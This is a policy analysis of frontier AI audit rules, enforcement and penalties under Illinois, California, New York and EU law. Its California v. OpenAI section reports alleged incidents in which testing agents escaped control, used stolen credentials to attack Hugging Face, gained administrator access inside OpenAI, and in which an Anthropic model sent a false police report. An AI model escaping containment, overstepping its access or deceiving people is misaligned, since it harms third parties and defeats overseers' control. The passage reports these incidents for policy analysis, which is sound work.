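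Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The act has nothing like the Sarbanes-Oxley rules on consulting work, rotation of lead partners, or auditors who leave for senior jobs at the client. Instead, the audit report must disclose any conflicts of interest among the auditor's staff.

An auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or hiring people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could probably qualify by bringing in a few specialists, since Illinois does not license AI auditors.

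The developer must hand over all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it has published under the act. It is unclear whether "materials" includes the staff or the model. The FRONTIER Act provides for a very similar compliance audit, but the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives adds "records, personnel, systems", so its auditor could interview a tester or rerun a test.

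For security, the developer may restrict note-taking and copying, and require the auditor to read documents on its premises. It has good reason to, because a leaked account of how to defeat a biological weapons filter would be dangerous. But without notes, an AI auditor cannot keep the kind of working papers that financial auditors must keep. A better rule would let the auditor keep full working papers on the developer's premises, sealed so that the developer cannot open them undetected.

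The auditor's report must contain:

- a description of whether the developer has "substantially complied" with section 10;
- any material deviations, the reasons for them, and advice on how to comply better;
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority;
- the names of the people who did the audit, their conflicts of interest and how the auditor manages them;
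- the method and the kind of information reviewed;
- the lead auditor's signature, "certifying the results of the audit".

The act requires the auditor to sign the audit report, but no officer of the developer has to sign a comparable document. However, the act's civil penalties apply only to developers, so it sets no penalty for an auditor who signs a false report.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. It must keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years. The developer makes the redactions, and officials who ask for the report are entitled only to the redacted version. SB 1047 would have given California's attorney general the full report on request, according to the California Legislature's summary of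 that bill. The Illinois act exempts full copies held by officials from the state's freedom of information law, so legislators perhaps expected officials to obtain them by other means, such as a subpoena.

### Compliance without adequacy

An auditor in Illinois has to decide whether the developer complied with section 10, including whether it followed its own framework, but not whether the framework is good enough. If a developer promised only "appropriate testing" and did some testing, the auditor has little to report.

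In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, an auditor would have had to decide whether OpenAI had followed its own table of safeguards, but not whether OpenAI's weak evidence about the model's autonomy justified releasing the model.

The assessment of internal controls goes somewhat further. An auditor could report that the head of safety has the formal power to delay a release but has never received test results in time to use it. Such a finding would be valuable even where the framework requires little. But the auditor's recommendations only have to concern how the developer ensures compliance, so advice to adopt a stricter danger threshold would go beyond the auditor's duty.

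One commenter on NTIA's study argued that AI audits should stay as close as possible to yes-or-no questions if auditors can be liable for false assurance, as financial auditors are. An auditor can defend a finding that a developer skipped a required test much more easily than a finding that its tests were inadequate. Illinois's narrow question is therefore a reasonable place to start, provided nobody mistakes a clean report for a finding that the model is safe.

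### Whether "generally accepted auditing standards" exist

The Illinois auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In the United States, "generally accepted auditing standards" is the established name for accountants' rules on auditing financial statements. Those rules cover matters such as confirming a bank balance, but not how to judge a safety test. The FRONTIER Act's drafters may have noticed the problem, because their version refers more loosely to "auditing approaches, best practices, frameworks, and methods".

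Accountants have a separate set of attestation standards for opinions on other subjects, such as whether a company has obeyed a law. Under these, an accountant may take the job only if there are suitable criteria, meaning relevant, objective, measurable and complete ones. This could make the Illinois audit stricter than it looks, if auditors are willing to upset a client. "Appropriate testing" is not measurable, so an accountant who applied the standards properly would have to decline to give an opinion on that promise or persuade the developer to write a more definite one. A developer with a vague framework might then get a worse report than a competitor with a precise one.

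There are still no such criteria for catastrophic AI risk. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, by the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that worked on several of the state bills, calls NIST's voluntary framework the only generally recognised one. The standards body ISO has also published a standard for AI management systems. Companies can seek certification against it, but it does not limit how dangerous a model may be. The Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry group, treated standards as a longer-term project in its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025). Government testing bodies have not finished developing standards either. In its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which represents nine countries and the EU, describes its purpose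 as building internationally recognised ways to evaluate advanced AI.

NTIA expected this delay and concluded that evaluators would meanwhile have to earn trust through their own criteria and methods. That is hard under the Illinois act if the developer redacts the method.

California Governor Newsom signed two bills on AI auditors in September 2026, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). Under SB 813, a state agency will convene working groups to write standards for independent verification organisations, private bodies that assess AI systems. AB 1405 sets up a public register, and Transparency Coalition reports that nobody may offer or conduct an AI audit without registering. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports that Newsom's office called these the nation's first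 standards for outside AI audits, though the working groups still have to write them.

Illinois therefore requires audits but has no standards for them, while California is preparing standards but does not require audits of frontier developers. If California's working groups finish before 2028, auditors in Illinois could adopt their standards as "best practices". Virginia's legislature has so far only asked a commission to recommend how the state should license AI auditors, and may consider a bill in early 2027.

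### Levels of assurance and three possible questions

The level of assurance is how much checking stands behind an auditor's opinion. For reasonable assurance, the auditor gathers enough evidence to make a positive statement:

> In our opinion, the developer complied with its framework in all material respects during 2028.

For limited assurance, the auditor does less, mainly asking questions and following up anything that looks wrong. The opinion takes a negative form:

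> Nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe the developer did not comply.

Auditors can also carry out a list of agreed tasks, such as rerunning ten tests, and report the results without giving any opinion.

The Illinois act does not specify a level of assurance. American attestation standards do not allow limited assurance on legal compliance or internal controls, so an accounting firm that follows them would have to provide reasonable assurance, which requires more work. A specialist AI evaluator who is not an accountant could probably do less work and still call the result an audit.

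The level of assurance an auditor can honestly offer depends on the question. NTIA distinguishes three questions, which also apply to frontier developers: whether a developer's claims are true, whether its controls are adequate, and whether it has reduced risks far enough.

An auditor can often give reasonable assurance about whether a developer followed its framework, if the framework makes specific promises. When a developer releases only three or four models a year, the auditor can follow every release from the first test to the final approval instead of taking a sample. A new California bill, SB 27, would apply the same kind of check to computing power. According to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), developers would publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing resources between reducing risk, research and serving customers, subject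 to independent verification. Outsiders can count machine-hours almost as easily as money, but they might disagree about which research counts as reducing risk.

To check whether a procedural control (such as a second signature before release) works, an auditor can test the evidence much as it would under section 404(b). Technical safeguards are harder to test. *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, by Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, explains that a model can respond differently to the same input, so one successful test does not verify the model.

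Suppose an auditor attacks a filter 1,000 times and never gets through. If each attack has a chance *p* of success, the chance of 1,000 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 0.3 per cent. The auditor can therefore be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about three such attacks in 1,000 would succeed. At that rate, criminals who made 100,000 attempts could still get through about 300 times. The calculation holds only if criminals use the same kinds of attack as the auditor, and they may invent better ones. The auditor could give reasonable assurance that the filter blocked all 1,000 attacks, but not that it will stop a determined attacker.

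No auditor can currently give reasonable assurance that a model is acceptably safe. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), by the digital rights group CDT, calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure, and finds little agreement on which risks matter most. How much risk is acceptable is also a value judgement, which auditors have no special authority to make.

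An auditor could judge whether a developer's risk assessment was competent by checking whether the tests suited the danger, whether the developer dealt with evidence against its conclusion, and whether it left a margin for error. British law sets a similar standard when it requires a "suitable and sufficient" assessment. Illinois should add this review to the audit, beginning with limited assurance while the standards are developing. However, an accounting firm might need a technical partner to sign that part.

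### What Europe's platform audits have produced

The European Union has experience of auditing judgements about risk. Article 37 of its Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. Auditors must check, among other things, whether a platform properly assessed the risks it creates for elections or children, and whether its precautions are "reasonable, proportionate and effective". The European Commission's rules require these audits to provide reasonable assurance.

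The auditor reaches a separate conclusion on each duty, which can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. The first reports came out in late 2024, mainly from large accounting and consulting firms, and several platforms received negative overall opinions. A negative opinion does not automatically lead to a fine, but the platform has a month to explain how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations or justify not doing so.

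Auditors also declined to reach a conclusion (issued a "disclaimer") on some duties that the Commission was already investigating. This was understandable, because an auditor doesn't want to contradict a regulator with more evidence, but an outside view would have been most useful on those duties.

The main dispute has been over method. While the Commission was drafting the rules, accountants warned that they could not easily give reasonable assurance on such open-ended duties without settled criteria. In practice they relied heavily on platforms' own definitions and benchmarks, so two platforms with positive conclusions had not necessarily met the same standard.

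Illinois can expect similar problems if an auditor has to examine conduct that the attorney general is also investigating. A statute could reduce these problems by requiring auditors to report the facts they found even when they decline to give an opinion. It should also require them to identify every definition they took from the developer.

### Licensed verifiers and embedded evaluators

Several American proposals would give outsiders a larger role than Illinois does:

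| Design | Who examines the developer | Who chooses them | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois audit | Private auditor | Developer | In law, from 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Private auditor, plus a licensed verifier for very large developers | Developer | Bill, since revised |
| White House accord | Outside auditor | Developer | Voluntary, due by 31 December |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the company | Federal government | Discussion draft |
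| ASSURE Act | Evaluators inside the company | State of California | Introduced on 7 December |

Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, licensed verifiers would judge whether a very large developer's framework, monitoring and safeguards achieve an acceptable level of catastrophic risk. To get a licence from the Commerce Department, a verifier would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan describing its tests and how it will keep them up to date. The department could revoke the licence if the verifier's methods became obsolete or if a model it had verified turned out not to be acceptably safe. In the second case, the verifier would keep its licence if it had identified the fault and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out.

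The verifier sends its report to the department and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot ask for changes before officials see it. The developer then has 14 days to set out what it will do, and the verifier has seven days to give an opinion on whether that is enough. If the verifier learns that a favourable finding no longer holds, it must report this within seven days. It must refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the commerce secretary within 72 hours, and the secretary can order the developer to stop using the model. Officials can see the unredacted report on request. These provisions are stronger than those for the Illinois audit.

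The system has two weaknesses. First, the duty to use a verifier might never begin. Very large developers need no verifier until a year after the first licensed organisation has room for a client, and the department may license an organisation only if its whole plan is adequate to ensure acceptable safety. A regulator applying that standard honestly might find that nobody qualifies. Second, the bill makes verifiers immune from lawsuits over catastrophes, except for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. Few organisations would risk verifying a frontier model without some protection, but the threat of ruin is part of what makes auditors careful, as Transparency Coalition argues with the example of Arthur Andersen. Under the bill, only the possible loss of a licence would replace that threat.

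The bill has changed since July. MLex (2026) reported in September that the bill would preempt new state duties on third-party audits. Trahan's revised version would spare stronger state laws but, according to Hashim and colleagues, would set no binding federal safety standards.

Under the White House accord, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will choose auditors before they know what those standards require. The accord brings auditors into the companies a year before Illinois does, but a company that dismissed its auditor would break only a voluntary commitment.

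The federal SAFE AI Act and California's ASSURE Act would instead place evaluators inside the companies. Hashim and colleagues report that the federal draft has one Republican backer and that most of its measures would take 18 months to come into force. The California bill, AB 1, would strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to assess a model for catastrophic risk before using it internally as well as before release, according to *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), from the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. The state would assign evaluators to companies that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development, a threshold that would cover well-funded start-ups with no revenue. Newsweek reports that the state's Office of Emergency Services could order a developer to suspend a model's training, use or release.

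Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *RTFB* that the attorney general is a co-sponsor of the bill and the Assembly's speaker is a co-author. Mowshowitz also credits the bill with carrying out recommendations from a report that Newsom's administration published in November. The bill would also lower the compute threshold to 10²⁵ operations, matching the EU's threshold.

An evaluator inside the company can see a dangerous result while there is still time to act on it, whereas an annual auditor may learn about it after the developer has released two newer models. However, evaluators who work inside a company may come to think like its staff. Critics have the same worry about American banking, where supervisors have long stationed examiners at the largest banks. California could reduce this risk by moving evaluators between companies every year or two, although each would then need time to learn a new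 company's systems.

### Who chooses and pays, and who is qualified

Illinois bans audit fees that depend on results, but auditors are still under pressure to please the developer, which chooses its auditor, pays the fee and decides whether to hire the same firm again. Only a handful of developers are large enough to need an audit, so a firm that audits four of them would lose about a quarter of its income from these audits if one left. A large accounting firm would depend less on any one developer, but Arthur Andersen had thousands of clients and still approved Enron's accounts.

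Strict independence rules could worsen the shortage of qualified auditors. The groups that know most about testing frontier models, such as METR, Apollo Research and Irregular, have learned much of it by working with developers, so a rule as strict as the Sarbanes-Oxley ban on consulting might exclude many of them. Firms that check hiring software for bias under a New York City law have experience auditing AI, but not testing whether a model can help build a weapon. People also move quickly between the industry and those who oversee it. By the time Ziosi and colleagues published their report on California's law, one of its writers had joined Anthropic, another had joined the state office that receives developers' risk summaries, and an adviser had joined OpenAI.

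Johnson (2026), in *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reports that more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September calling for standards for independent evaluators. An earlier version of California's AB 1405, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed in 2025, would have barred audit firms from silencing or punishing employees who report the firm's violations to the state. This protection matters because a junior auditor may be the only person who knows that a partner softened a finding. The FRONTIER Act would require the Government Accountability Office to report every year on whether there are enough verifiers and whether they are independent.

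The most direct remedy is for a regulator to assign the auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested this on factories in Gujarat, India. Factories normally hired their own pollution auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit even when the true figure was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had others repeat some of their measurements. The auditors reported far more honestly, and the factories cut their pollution.

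The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not prove that assignment alone would work. A chimney measurement is also easier to repeat than a judgement about an AI model. Still, a second team could recheck whether a developer ran a promised test, or repeat a sample of attacks on a filter.

Illinois could adopt most of this design with a modest amendment. Its act already makes large developers share the state's costs of administering the law, and the same fee could pay for state-assigned auditors. Each developer could reject one candidate over a conflict of interest or security concern if it gave its reasons in writing. The state should keep the same auditor for two or three years, long enough to learn the developer's systems, and then assign another.

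## Breach, proof and penalties

An auditor who finds that a developer skipped a promised test can report it but cannot impose a penalty. Under the state laws, the attorney general has to sue and prove a breach that the statute defines. A poor assessment is the hardest kind of breach to prove, and the state laws largely leave it out.

### Kinds of breach, from easiest to hardest to prove

| Breach | What the enforcer must show | The developer's likely defence |
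|---|---|---|
| No assessment | The law applied and the developer has nothing to produce | The company or model fell below the thresholds |
| Late assessment | The model came out before the document | The update was too small to be a "substantial modification" |
| Failure to follow the framework | The framework promised something that the developer did not do | The promise meant something else |
| False statement | The statement was wrong or misleading on an important point | The company believed it and had good grounds |
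| Inadequate assessment | A competent developer would have tested more or reached a different conclusion | Experts disagree about the right tests |

Anyone can spot a missing or late publication, because developers have to publish by the day of release. To prove that a developer broke its framework, the enforcer usually needs internal records as well. If the framework says that two outside teams will attack a filter before release, and the records show that only one did, the breach is hard to dispute. A case about a false statement often depends on what the company knew. To prove that an assessment was inadequate, the enforcer needs experts who can say what a competent developer would have done.

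SB 53 penalises large developers for failing to publish or send a required document, making a banned statement, failing to report an incident, or failing to comply with their own frameworks. It sets no penalty for a poor assessment itself, so an enforcer could at most argue that a summary without real results is not the "compliant" document the penalty clause requires. Because the clause covers only large developers, a smaller developer that publishes nothing breaks the law but faces no penalty under the clause. In the EU a poor evaluation is itself a breach, because Article 55 of the AI Act requires methods that reflect the state of the art.

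### False statements made in good faith

The state laws ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban does not apply to a statement that was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances.

Suppose a developer announces that its filter blocks 99 per cent of requests for help with weapons, and outsiders later show that it blocks only 80 per cent. If competent tests had produced the 99 per cent figure, the exception applies. If the executives believed the figure but nobody had checked whether the tests used the released version, they were honest but probably not reasonable. If a more recent internal test had shown 80 per cent before the announcement, they were not acting in good faith.

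Without an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith, developers would say as little as possible, since tests of AI models often turn out to be wrong. The reasonableness condition stops executives from protecting themselves by not asking questions. SB 53 does not specify who has to prove good faith, but California courts usually put that burden on whoever relies on an exception.

The exception covers only statements, so it does not excuse a developer that breaks its framework by an honest mistake. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI's argument that its wording was ambiguous might have excused a public claim of compliance, but not a missing safeguard.

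### A missing assessment and a poor one

The easiest breach to prove is a failure to hand over a risk assessment. Under Britain's Online Safety Act this is separate from failing to carry one out, so the regulator, Ofcom, does not have to prove that the assessment does not exist. In 2025 Ofcom asked 4chan, an anonymous American message board, for its assessment of the risk from illegal content, and 4chan did not supply one. That October Ofcom fined it £20,000, plus £100 a day for up to 60 days, for ignoring requests for information.

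In March 2026 Ofcom fined 4chan a further £520,000. Only £50,000 of this was for failing to assess the risk of illegal content, and most of the rest was for having no age checks. 4chan argues that British law does not bind an American company with no business in Britain, and it refused to pay. Some file-sharing services that Ofcom was investigating at about the same time blocked British visitors instead. Frontier developers would find it much harder to withdraw, because they sell to businesses across Britain and the EU.

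The European Commission took on a harder case against Temu, an online marketplace. The EU's Digital Services Act required Temu to assess the risk that sellers would offer illegal goods on its site. The Commission opened an investigation in October 2024 and preliminarily found in July 2025 that the assessment was inadequate, because it relied on general industry information rather than on information about Temu's own marketplace. Investigators who shopped on the site for the Commission found that customers were very likely to come across illegal products, including baby toys and small electronics. Under the Act, Temu could respond before a final decision, which can carry a fine of up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover.

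The Commission needed nine months and its own shopping exercise to reach even a preliminary view. The equivalent for an AI model would be officials running their own weapons or hacking tests and comparing the results with the developer's report. The AI Act gives the Commission the power to do this, but SB 53 does not give California that power.

### California v. OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the attack on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. Bonta alleges that hundreds of OpenAI's agents, running on experimental models, got onto the public internet in July and attacked the platform for about two and a half days. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), the agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability.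 OpenAI has said it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

The state's main allegations are that OpenAI:

- left out or removed safeguards while testing these models, although it builds safeguards into the models it releases;
- told the public that it tested under strict control and constant oversight;
- ignored or missed signs, in the weeks before the attack, that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's computers;
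- failed to comply with its own internal policies;
- admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give investigators details of all the incidents.

In another incident described in the complaint, swarms of agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It also told reporters that it had published technical and independent reports on the attack and strengthened its safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026), which summarises British press coverage, adds that OpenAI called most of the incidents low in severity, and that Anthropic, Meta and Google have reported similar attacks by their own models. Those companies' reports may help OpenAI show that even careful developers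 cannot yet contain their agents reliably, but they do not rebut the allegation that OpenAI missed weeks of warnings, which is the strongest part of the state's case if the evidence supports it.

#### Why the state chose general laws

The complaint's caption cites the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the Civil Code's section on public nuisance. The first eight paragraphs, which summarise the state's case, do not mention SB 53, though the state could still rely on a breach of it as an "unlawful" practice.

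The attack itself appears to fall outside SB 53. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Politico report that the law's disclosure and enforcement rules did not cover it. SB 53 requires developers to report a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone. They must also report harm from a catastrophic risk, but the damage here was far below the $1 billion threshold. The state might have argued that the attack fit another category, in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring. But the deception must show a materially greater catastrophic risk and happen outside a test designed to provoke it.

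Some of the state's allegations closely resemble breaches of SB 53, in particular the misleading statements and the failure to follow internal policies. The general laws still offer the state several advantages:

- **Intent.** A statement can be "fraudulent" under the Unfair Competition Law if it is likely to deceive the public, even if the company believed it. SB 53 would excuse a statement that was honest and reasonable.
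- **Scope.** The state can rely on any internal policy or public promise, not only on OpenAI's legal framework.
- **Remedies.** SB 53's penalty clause provides only for money. In this suit the state wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and, as Boone reports, give up any profits from them.
- **Size.** The Unfair Competition Law allows up to $2,500 per violation with no overall cap, so 400 violations would equal the maximum for one breach of SB 53. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic implants, at $1,250 per violation.

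However, the general laws are vaguer. To establish a public nuisance, the state must prove a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right that the whole community shares, and OpenAI can argue that an attack on one company does not qualify. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026) quotes Bonta summarising the law at a press conference as "don't build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards". That is a duty of care, which SB 53 does not impose. Developers who resist detailed safety duties may therefore have to defend themselves under much less predictable ones.

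#### OpenAI's request to strengthen SB 53

On 21 August, a month after it disclosed the attack, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. It had lobbied against the law the year before. Its proposal would require developers to monitor these models for serious incidents and meet stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

According to Constantin, OpenAI defined these incidents narrowly, as conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. That definition covers the Hugging Face attack but not the breach of OpenAI's own systems. It would probably also exclude an incident cited in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), in which an Anthropic model sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. A better definition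 would cover any unauthorised action on a real system, including the developer's own.

The request could also hurt OpenAI's competitors. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, said the extra costs could create a "moat" around established firms (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI said its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Legislators could largely avoid the problem by applying the duties only to large developers, although that would exempt well-funded start-ups with equally dangerous models.

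### Whether the penalties are large enough to deter

| Law | Maximum penalty | Who imposes it |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | A court, if the attorney general sues |
| New York and Illinois | $1 million for a first violation, then $3 million | A court, if the attorney general sues |
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The Commission, with review by the EU's Court of Justice |

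The New York figures leave out the smaller penalties that the state's new AI office can impose itself.

*Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Fortune, November 2026) puts the company's third-quarter revenue at $17 billion. At that rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes and $3 million in less than 25.

A fine does not need to be large compared with a company's revenue to deter it. It has to be large compared with what the company saves by breaking the law. A company that cares only about money will comply if

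*C* < *p* × *F*

where *C* is the cost of complying, *p* is the probability that an enforcer detects and proves a breach, and *F* is the penalty.

Suppose a developer with an annual turnover of $50 billion can run a proper set of tests for $4 million. If it skips them, it has a one-in-five chance of a penalty. Under California's cap, the expected penalty is 0.2 × $1 million, or $200,000, so the developer saves $3.8 million on average by breaking the law. The penalty would have to exceed $20 million to deter it. Better detection alone wouldn't be enough, because even a guaranteed $1 million penalty is less than the cost of the tests. Under the EU's cap, the maximum penalty is $1.5 billion and the expected penalty is $300 million, far more than the tests cost.

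Delay can cost much more than testing. If $4 million of tests also delay a product that earns $20 million a day by ten days, compliance costs $204 million. The EU's maximum penalty still deters the developer if the chance of incurring it is one in five, because the expected penalty is $300 million. At one in ten, the expected penalty falls to $150 million, which is less than the cost of compliance. Regulators seldom impose the maximum, so these figures overstate the EU law's deterrent effect.

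Being caught may cost a company more than the fine. If exposure would also cost the developer $100 million in lost customers and lawsuits, the expected loss under California's law rises to about $20 million. That is enough to persuade the developer to pay for the tests but not to accept the delay. Many employees will also follow a law without weighing the expected loss. But if the state laws depend mainly on publicity, they will work best against companies that have a reputation to protect, and only when someone discovers the violation.

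Fortune (2026) suggested that penalties under SB 53 could run into the millions, depending on how serious a breach is and how long it lasts. A court would have to find several violations to impose a penalty that large, and the law does not specify whether using a model for 60 days without a promised safeguard is one violation or 60. Counting each day separately would raise the maximum from $1 million to $60 million.

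Earlier bills had higher caps. New York's original act allowed $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. California's vetoed SB 1047 reserved its largest penalties for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat. It capped these at 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, rising to 30 per cent for later violations. If that computing power cost $1 billion, the penalty for a first violation could have reached $100 million. A cap based on training costs would also allow a meaningful fine against a start-up with no revenue, whereas a cap based on turnover would allow almost none. Legislators could set the cap at whichever of the two is higher.

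### Sanctions other than fines

Some Commission orders could hurt a developer far more than the state fines. If the Commission has serious and substantiated concerns about systemic risk, it can require a developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, although a recall cannot retrieve weights that people have already downloaded.

American regulators have sometimes made companies destroy models. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission ordered Everalbum, the maker of a photo app, to delete facial recognition models it had built from users' pictures after misleading them. For a frontier model that cost $1 billion to train, such an order would cost the developer a thousand times California's maximum penalty. A court would probably hesitate to order the destruction of such a valuable product over a missing document, but might do so if the developer could not contain the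 model.

Sanctions can also fall on individuals. The Florida Attorney General's Office is suing OpenAI under the state's consumer protection law and wants the court to hold its chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. In Britain, prosecutors can charge a senior manager whom a platform has named to Ofcom for failing to take reasonable steps to ensure the company answers a request for information. This offence is easier to prove than a false certificate under section 906 because prosecutors do not have to show what the manager believed about a complicated risk. The American frontier laws have no equivalent.

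### How breaches come to light

How likely a violation is to be detected depends on who can observe a developer's internal work. In the Hugging Face case, the victim noticed the attack before OpenAI or any regulator did. Outside groups can compare a developer's published documents with one another, as the Midas Project did with OpenAI's, but they usually cannot tell whether the company ran the tests it describes.

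**Incident reports.** Developers have to report serious incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. The definition of a serious incident is so narrow that OpenAI apparently had no duty to report the July attack. A developer may also fail to notice an incident, as OpenAI did.

**Investigative powers.** State attorneys general rely mainly on subpoenas. Bonta served one on OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). According to the complaint, OpenAI responded with publicly available information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. A court can enforce a subpoena, but that takes time. The European Commission has stronger powers under the AI Act. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts,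 and ask for access to the source code. If a developer refuses access or supplies misleading information, the Commission can fine it up to the same 3 per cent.

Officials also need staff who can understand the material under review. Hirst and Hossain report in *California Continues to Lead on AI With New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* that Bonta's office planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists".

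**Whistleblowers.** An employee can reveal a breach that leaves no trace outside the company, such as a test that the safety team skipped or a result left out of a summary. The state laws forbid developers to punish employees who report a violation or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. California also bans contracts that would stop them from reporting. In 2024, OpenAI admitted that its exit agreements had threatened departing staff with the loss of their shares if they criticised the company. It then dropped the terms.

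The special protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, as Latham & Watkins explain for Illinois. An engineer on another team who discovers that a monitor has been switched off for weeks would have to rely on more general whistleblower laws. Any employee who notices a breach should have the same protection.

The state laws offer no reward to whistleblowers, whereas the Securities and Exchange Commission pays them 10 to 30 per cent of what it collects in cases worth more than $1 million. The same shares of a $1 million penalty under SB 53 would be $100,000 to $300,000, probably much less than a senior researcher would give up by losing a job at a frontier developer. Low penalties therefore weaken deterrence both directly and by leaving too little money to reward the people who could expose a breach.

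### Who may sue

Only the attorney general can sue for penalties under the three state laws. This protects developers from many private claims over paperwork, but it makes enforcement depend on one office's budget and politics. In the EU, only the Commission enforces the duties on general-purpose models, although companies that build products on a model can file complaints about its developer.

Private groups have sued by other routes. On 12 November 2026, four days before Bonta sued, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the Unfair Competition Law. They seek an injunction because private claimants cannot collect civil penalties under that law. They must also show that they lost money or property as a result of the challenged practice. The California Supreme Court made this easier for advocacy groups in 2023,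 when it held that an organisation can count staff time it had to spend responding to the practice. Bot Mutiny also lists a nonprofit's suit against OpenAI under California's computer crime law.

Private groups could try to use a breach of SB 53 as the "unlawful" practice in such a suit. Only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, but the statute does not clearly rule out a private request for an injunction. If courts allowed such requests, many more people could enforce the duty to evaluate, including some who want to stop frontier development altogether.

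### Who has to prove what

An enforcer normally has to prove every part of a breach, even when the developer holds nearly all the evidence. A statute can change this with a presumption, which makes the court accept a fact unless the other side disproves it.

SB 53 already shifts the burden of proof in whistleblower disputes. An employee must show that reporting a danger contributed to their dismissal or other punishment. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. The employee therefore does not need a written admission of retaliation.

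Breaking the duty to evaluate could also hurt a developer in an ordinary lawsuit. Under California's Evidence Code, a court presumes that a defendant was careless if its violation of a statute harmed someone the statute was meant to protect, in a way the statute was meant to prevent. The defendant can rebut this by showing that it did what a sensible person trying to obey the law would have done. Victims of an AI disaster could use this rule, but they would still have to show that a proper assessment would have prevented their injuries.

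The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products, including software, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. A court must presume that a product was defective if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence when ordered to, or if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the harm in question. Only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, so Hugging Face could not have used it. But it gives developers a good reason to keep their test results, since they could lose a case if a file is missing.

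A presumption can also work in the developer's favour. Colorado's 2024 act on AI in decisions such as hiring and lending, as first passed, presumed that a company had taken reasonable care if it had met the act's requirements. This rewards companies that comply, but it can also give legal protection to a company whose assessment was weak. Under a law on frontier AI, a developer should get a presumption of care only if an independent auditor has found its assessment adequate as well as complete.

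In a British prosecution for failing to do everything "reasonably practicable" to keep people safe at work, the employer has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more. The same rule would be harsh for AI penalties, because a developer can nearly always run another test. A narrower and fairer rule would have the court presume that a legally required assessment was never carried out if the developer cannot produce the record of it. A careful developer could easily disprove this, and a developer that had destroyed its records would gain nothing by doing so.

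## Whether duties to assess risk change what companies do

A developer can meet every deadline, file every document and still build its models exactly as it would have without the law. Most of the evidence on whether such duties change what companies do comes from older duties on factories, food plants and employers.

### Management-based regulation

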